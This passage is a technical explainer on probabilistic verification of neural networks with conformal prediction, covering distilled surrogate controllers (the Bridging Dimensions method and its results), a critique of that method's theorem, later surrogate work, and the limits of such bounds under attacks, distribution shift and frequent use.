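r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If r is greater than k, the limit is infinite. The method works because the new error is equally likely to take any place in the order of all k + 1 errors.

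With 60 known errors and α = 0.05, r is ⌈57.95⌉ = 58, so the limit is the third-largest error. The new error falls below it with probability 58/61, or 95.1%. A finite limit needs at least 19 known errors at 95% and 9,999 at 99.99%.

The 95% is an average over possible samples of 60 errors. In about 42% of samples, the resulting limit covers less than 95% of future errors, and in about 5% it covers less than 90%. A claim about one particular limit therefore needs a separate confidence level, just as a claim from plain sampling does.

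### Distilled controllers with widened reachable sets

*Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to transfer a verification result from small distilled networks to a large controller that chooses actions from camera images. Closed-loop verifiers such as POLAR can't analyse the large controller because they need equations for how each input changes over time, and nobody has those for thousands of pixels. The distilled controllers read physical quantities such as position and speed, so POLAR can analyse them together with the equations of motion.

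The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the image controller from random starting states and record its states and actions. Train a small controller to choose the same actions. The training also keeps the controller's Lipschitz constant low, which limits how sharply its output can change and makes verification more precise.
2. Use POLAR to compute a reachable tube, a sequence of sets that contain every state the system can reach at each time step under the small controller.
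3. Run both controllers from new random starts. For each start, record the largest distance between the two trajectories at any time step, and compute a conformal limit on that distance.
4. Widen every set in the tube by this limit, and check whether the final set lies inside the target.
5. Where the limit is too large, divide the starting region and train a controller for each part. Where the tube itself is too wide, train again with a lower Lipschitz constant.

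An alternative to steps 3 and 4 is to compare the controllers' actions instead of their trajectories, widen the small controller's output range, and recompute the tube. This tends to give wider tubes because the extra range is added again at every time step.

Geng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym: a pendulum, a car that has to climb a hill, and a cart that balances a pole. They set α to 0.05 and sampled 60 trajectories in each small region of starting states. To judge the results, they simulated ten runs from each cell of a fine grid and counted the cell as safe if all ten reached the target. The table shows the share of safe cells that each method verified, with four small controllers for the pendulum and the cart and ten for the car. The "sampling only" column uses conformal prediction without a distilled controller.

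| System | Sampling only | Trajectory method | Action method | Correct "safe" verdicts, trajectory method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 65.6% | 79.4% | 40.5% | 99.85% |
| Mountain car | 46.9% | 72.1% | 26.6% | 97.9% |
| Cartpole | 67.0% | 74.5% | 72.4% | 100.0% |

The trajectory method verified more than sampling alone on every system, which suggests that the reachability analysis helps. On the pendulum, it needed several controllers to do so, because a single controller verified only 46.6%. About one in 48 "safe" verdicts for the mountain car was wrong according to the simulations. That is within the 5% allowance, but a sound worst-case verifier would allow no wrong "safe" verdicts.

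The paper's theorem is stronger than the conformal limit supports. The limit covers the trajectory from one random start with probability 95%, but the theorem states that, with the same probability, the widened tube contains the trajectories from all starts in the region. Suppose the two controllers behave identically from 99% of starts and differ greatly from the other 1%. A sample of 60 then has a 98% chance of including at most two of the bad starts. In that case the limit is zero, so the tube stays as it was and can miss every trajectory from the bad starts. A safe reading is that the tube contains the trajectory from a random start with probability at least 95%, averaged over samples.

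Even this reading requires the team to draw new trajectories after the last round of training and compute the limit from those, because step 5 keeps a controller once its sampled limit is small enough. That favours controllers whose samples happened to give a small limit.

The method also assumes that each state always produces the same image. Geng and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the state before generating the image. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, the trajectory method verified 53% of safe cells instead of 79%, and no "safe" verdict was wrong. Changes in lighting or weather could affect images less regularly than this noise does.

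### Later work on surrogates

Other researchers also verify a small surrogate network and widen the result by a conformal limit. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) lists several such methods for systems whose equations are unknown. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) combines a ReLU surrogate with principal component analysis, which expresses correlated errors along a few main directions.

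*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) applies the approach to a single large network, in one example with 60 hidden layers of 100 neurons each and 784 inputs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A surrogate gave a more accurate output set than an earlier approach with the same guarantee.

For controllers that depend on cameras, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets the conformal limit vary with the state, so it can be tight where perception is reliable and wide where it isn't. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a model that produces one image for each state, so a verifier can follow a set of states through the image controller itself, without distillation. The proof applies to the real system only if the model's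 images match the camera's closely enough.

### Attackers and changed conditions

A probabilistic bound allows rare failures, and an attacker can deliberately choose inputs that cause them. In the three-neuron example, anyone who can set both inputs to 1 can make f violate its limit every time.

In high dimensions, the exceptions can also cover more of each input's range than their probability suggests. In the CIFAR-10 test, exceptions may occupy 0.01% of a region in which 30 pixels vary. If each pixel counts as one value, a box that covers 73% of every pixel's range fits within that allowance, because it occupies 0.73³⁰, or about 0.008%, of the region. The certificate doesn't rule out such a box of exceptions, though there may not be one. If there is, an attacker could reach it by making all 30 pixels somewhat brighter.

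A change in the distribution can make rare exceptions common. If no input becomes more than c times as likely, the probability of an exception grows by at most a factor of c. Moving from the whole square to the corner where both inputs exceed 0.9 makes those inputs 100 times as likely, and the probability of a difference above 0.5 rises from 0.5% to 50%, which is the largest increase possible under this limit.

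*Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) uses robust conformal inference, which adjusts the limit in advance for a change of this kind. Any such adjustment requires an assumed maximum size for the change. With c = 10, for instance, keeping a 95% guarantee after the change requires a 99.5% guarantee before it, and therefore at least 199 known errors instead of 19.

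Frequent use also makes rare failures matter. A controller that makes ten decisions a second and stays within ε on 99.99% of them exceeds ε about once every 17 minutes on average. If failures cluster in particular situations, there may be none for hours and then many in a row.

### When a worst-case bound is too loose

A worst-case bound that is loose at first may become much tighter when the input region is split. In an ACAS Xu example from the documentation of RM2PT's *VeriPrune*, the first pass proved only that the outputs of a network and its pruned copy differed by less than about 770. After splitting the input region 2,619 times, which took 2.4 seconds, the tool proved that they differed by at most 0.05. Splitting this finely is practical only for networks with few inputs.

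Sometimes a worst-case statement can't be proved with any amount of computing because it is false. Teuber and colleagues note that proving Top-1 equivalence over large parts of the input space is typically impossible, since pruning always changes some behaviour. A worst-case verifier would then reject both a network that disagrees with the original on 0.5% of inputs and one that disagrees on 10%. A team choosing between them could instead compare their probabilities of disagreement.

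Probabilistic bounds are most useful when the inputs come from a known random process and occasional errors are tolerable, as with sensor noise in a system that has an independent safety check. The team can compare the probability that the bound fails with the failure rate the system can accept. Probabilistic bounds are a poor basis for security claims and for safety claims about conditions that nobody has sampled. For those claims, a team without a usable worst-case bound can directly verify the network it deploys, or restrict the inputs to a region where a worst-case proof succeeds.
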